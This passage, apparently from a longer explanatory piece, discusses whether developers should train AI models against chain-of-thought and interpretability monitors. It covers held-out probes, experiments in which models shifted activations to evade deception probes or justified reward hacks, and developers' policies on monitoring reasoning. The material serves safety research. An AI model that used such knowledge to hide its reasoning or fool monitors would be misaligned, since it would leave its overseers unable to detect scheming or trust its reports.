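After 22 tests, a pass provides as little evidence as it does when training has targeted the tool directly. Real versions of one model resemble each other, so their results would not be independent, and that evidence would probably weaken more slowly.

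*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares this to the problem of multiple comparisons in statistics, where a researcher who runs enough tests will find something by luck. A standard remedy is to make each test stricter. If about 10% of dishonest models may get through over ten tests, each test can let through only 1%. Honest models would probably fail a stricter test more often too. Millidge also suggests that developers never train against some of their tools, and that they abandon the whole process if any of those tools raises an alarm.

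A tool can also become less reliable when developers use it to choose between methods. The reply to MacDermott recommends running a good test on throwaway models to learn which training ideas are bad. Suppose that every method makes 10% of models honest and that all honest models pass the test. Half of the methods let 2% of dishonest models pass and the other half let 18% pass, for an average of 10%. Methods of the first kind produce a passing model 12% of the time and methods of the second kind 26% of the time. But a passing model has an 85% chance of being honest under the first kind and only 38% under the second. A developer who keeps the methods with the highest pass rate will therefore discard the ones whose passing models are more likely to be honest.

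Earlier failures affect how much a later pass means. A commenter on the reply pointed out that training ideas come from the same community and probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of a developer's models are honest and an even chance that none are. If the first model tested passes, it has a 53% chance of being honest. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only a 34% chance. The tool is as accurate as before, but the failures suggest that none of the developer's ideas work.

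### Training with some tools and testing with others

In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, co-founder Tom McGrath proposes that developers use one set of interpretability techniques for training and a different set for testing.

A tool used in training has to run on a vast number of examples, so it must use little compute on each one. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so testing can use far more compute. McGrath suggests using sparse autoencoders and similar tools for training. For testing, he would reserve activation oracles (models that answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations) and AI agents that investigate a network over a long period.

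The earlier example can also show what a second tool could add. The developer now applies a held-out tool to the models that passed the test after training. Every honest model passes this second check.

| Remaining dishonest models that pass the held-out tool | Chance of honesty, if training left 10% honest | Chance of honesty, if training made 60% honest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 94% |
| 50% | 20% | 77% |
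| 90% | 12% | 65% |

Training on one tool and testing with a held-out one can work very well if the two are independent. The held-out tool adds little if dishonest models that fool the first tool usually fool it too, which is a risk because both tools analyze the same network.

Goodfire acknowledges this limit. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, and they might all fail on a network that violated it. McGrath is therefore more hopeful about very flexible tools, which may be able to read representations that simpler ones cannot. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run.

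In the earlier example, every activation moved by 4 along −w and the probe's recall fell to 2.3%. The same shift can make a held-out linear probe fail too, if its weight vector is similar enough to w. Suppose the held-out probe started with the same average scores and threshold. If the cosine similarity between its weight vector and w is 0.25, about the average among Wehner and Fritz's ten probes, its scores fall by 1 and its recall is still 84%. If the similarity is 0.9, its scores fall by 3.6 and its recall is about 5%.

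A fresh probe would correct for such a shift, so a tool built after training may be a better test than one built before it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats testing tools as more or less held out depending on how closely their failures match those of the training tools.

Few people have measured this. The AUC of Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes fell about a third as much as that of the probe used in the loss, but chance could explain the difference. All of these were linear probes on one layer. A commenter on the April post suggested a broader experiment that would train a model against one of several methods of detecting bad behaviour, then measure how much worse the others become at detecting the bad behaviour that remains. This would provide measurements for the first column of the table.

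### Training against many monitors at once

The April post goes further than McGrath and tentatively suggests that developers could train against a large and varied set of monitors. Each monitor misses some bad behaviour, but to evade the whole set a model would have to learn bad behaviour that all of them miss, and good behaviour might be easier to learn.

In support, the post cites an Anthropic experiment in which models trained against two different monitors together did not learn to use their reasoning to get past both. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, from the research group FAR, trained models against deception probes in a coding environment that the models could exploit. Some models changed their activations so the probe no longer responded, and others justified the hack in their output, but a strong enough penalty and anchor produced honest models. The post also cites Cundy and Gleave's finding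 that accurate lie detectors led to honesty.

It also repeats Josh Levy's comment on OpenAI's experiment with a penalty on reasoning. The monitor in that experiment could read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model only had to change what it wrote to avoid the penalty. Levy thinks that if the monitor had seen everything, solving the task honestly might have been easier than fooling it.

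These results show that hiding is not inevitable. But the experimenters could recognise dishonest models in another way, such as by using the labelled answers in Cundy and Gleave's dataset. A developer who trains against every available monitor has no other way to tell whether a model is dishonest.

This was the main criticism in the comments. One commenter agreed with Nanda that there is no deep reason to train on behaviour but not on reasoning, yet insisted that developers keep at least one test and never train on it or anything remotely similar. The commenter thought written reasoning was the best candidate. Another pointed out that only a held-out test could show whether the central hope in the post, that good behaviour is more likely than hidden misbehaviour, had come true, and said that giving up on one would be a desperate measure.

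The post's author replied that developers can also think through a training setup and judge which outcome it favours. The author added that parents don't usually avoid teaching their children how to behave in some situations just to keep those situations as a test of character, but admitted that the analogy is imperfect. Judgements about training setups are also weak evidence about neural networks, and the author conceded that intuitions about training runs are often wrong.

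The second commenter also worried about developers' motives for training on a model's reasoning. The post treats such training as more acceptable for reducing careless work and reward hacking than for removing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. But if a model learns from ordinary product training to keep its reasoning tidy, developers may lose the evidence that would have revealed scheming.

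The post's other suggestion avoids some of this pressure. Instead of penalising misbehaviour that a monitor catches, developers could repair the environment that rewarded it, discard the example, or write down the general principle that the model broke and train the model to reason about that principle. The author expects the last option to generalise better to misbehaviour that monitors miss. But it still uses the monitor to decide what the model learns, so it would break Mowshowitz's rule.

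### Developers' policies in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sets the industry's own norm as a preference rather than a ban, recommending in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", all else being equal. The Forum also asks developers to publish tests of how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, and to report the results when they release a model.

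OpenAI and Google have gone further. OpenAI's policy is not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning, though it has done so by accident. Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa illustrate why with a case in which the company did so by accident. According to the April post, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman has said that the judge that scores answers in alignment training does not see the reasoning. Redwood Research's account of Anthropic's repeated errors shows how easily a company can break such a rule.

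These rules leave some gaps. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, fine-tunes a model on written reasoning about safety rules, and hides the reasoning from the judge only during later reinforcement learning. The April post's author thinks this is probably fine, because the reasoning and the answer both follow the same safety rules. A critical commenter who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before safety training reported that their reasoning contained fewer strange repeated phrases, but accepted that this didn't prove the fine-tuning was to blame.

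The policies also concern written reasoning, whereas much of the dispute between Nanda and Schoen is about activations. OpenAI's account of its monitoring system, which includes activation probes, has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade. OpenAI calls the ability to monitor its models "a core pillar" of its safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. Training that weakened a monitor without anyone noticing would also weaken the safety case.

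*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes replacing rules about training methods with a rule about results. ("Neuralese" means reasoning in internal numbers instead of words.) Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after evaluators had tried their best to bring out that ability. The monitor could use any interpretability tool that the company uses. Developers could then train on reasoning, but they would have to show that their monitors still worked.

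A critic of the proposal replied that companies would be arguing about the test after spending heavily on a model they badly wanted to use. A failed test might require an expensive new training run, so they would be tempted to patch the model with a little fine-tuning instead. The test would also cover only the kinds of sabotage evaluators had thought of, whereas written reasoning sometimes reveals problems nobody was looking for. The critic preferred to combine a rule about results with a ban on certain architectures, or to have companies publish their monitoring results and an outside body check the methods.

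The proposal's author replied that it is easier to get a company to abandon a technique once there is clear evidence of harm. The critic doubted that such evidence would come in time, because a new architecture might make monitoring worse over several generations of models, and by then the company might depend on that architecture.
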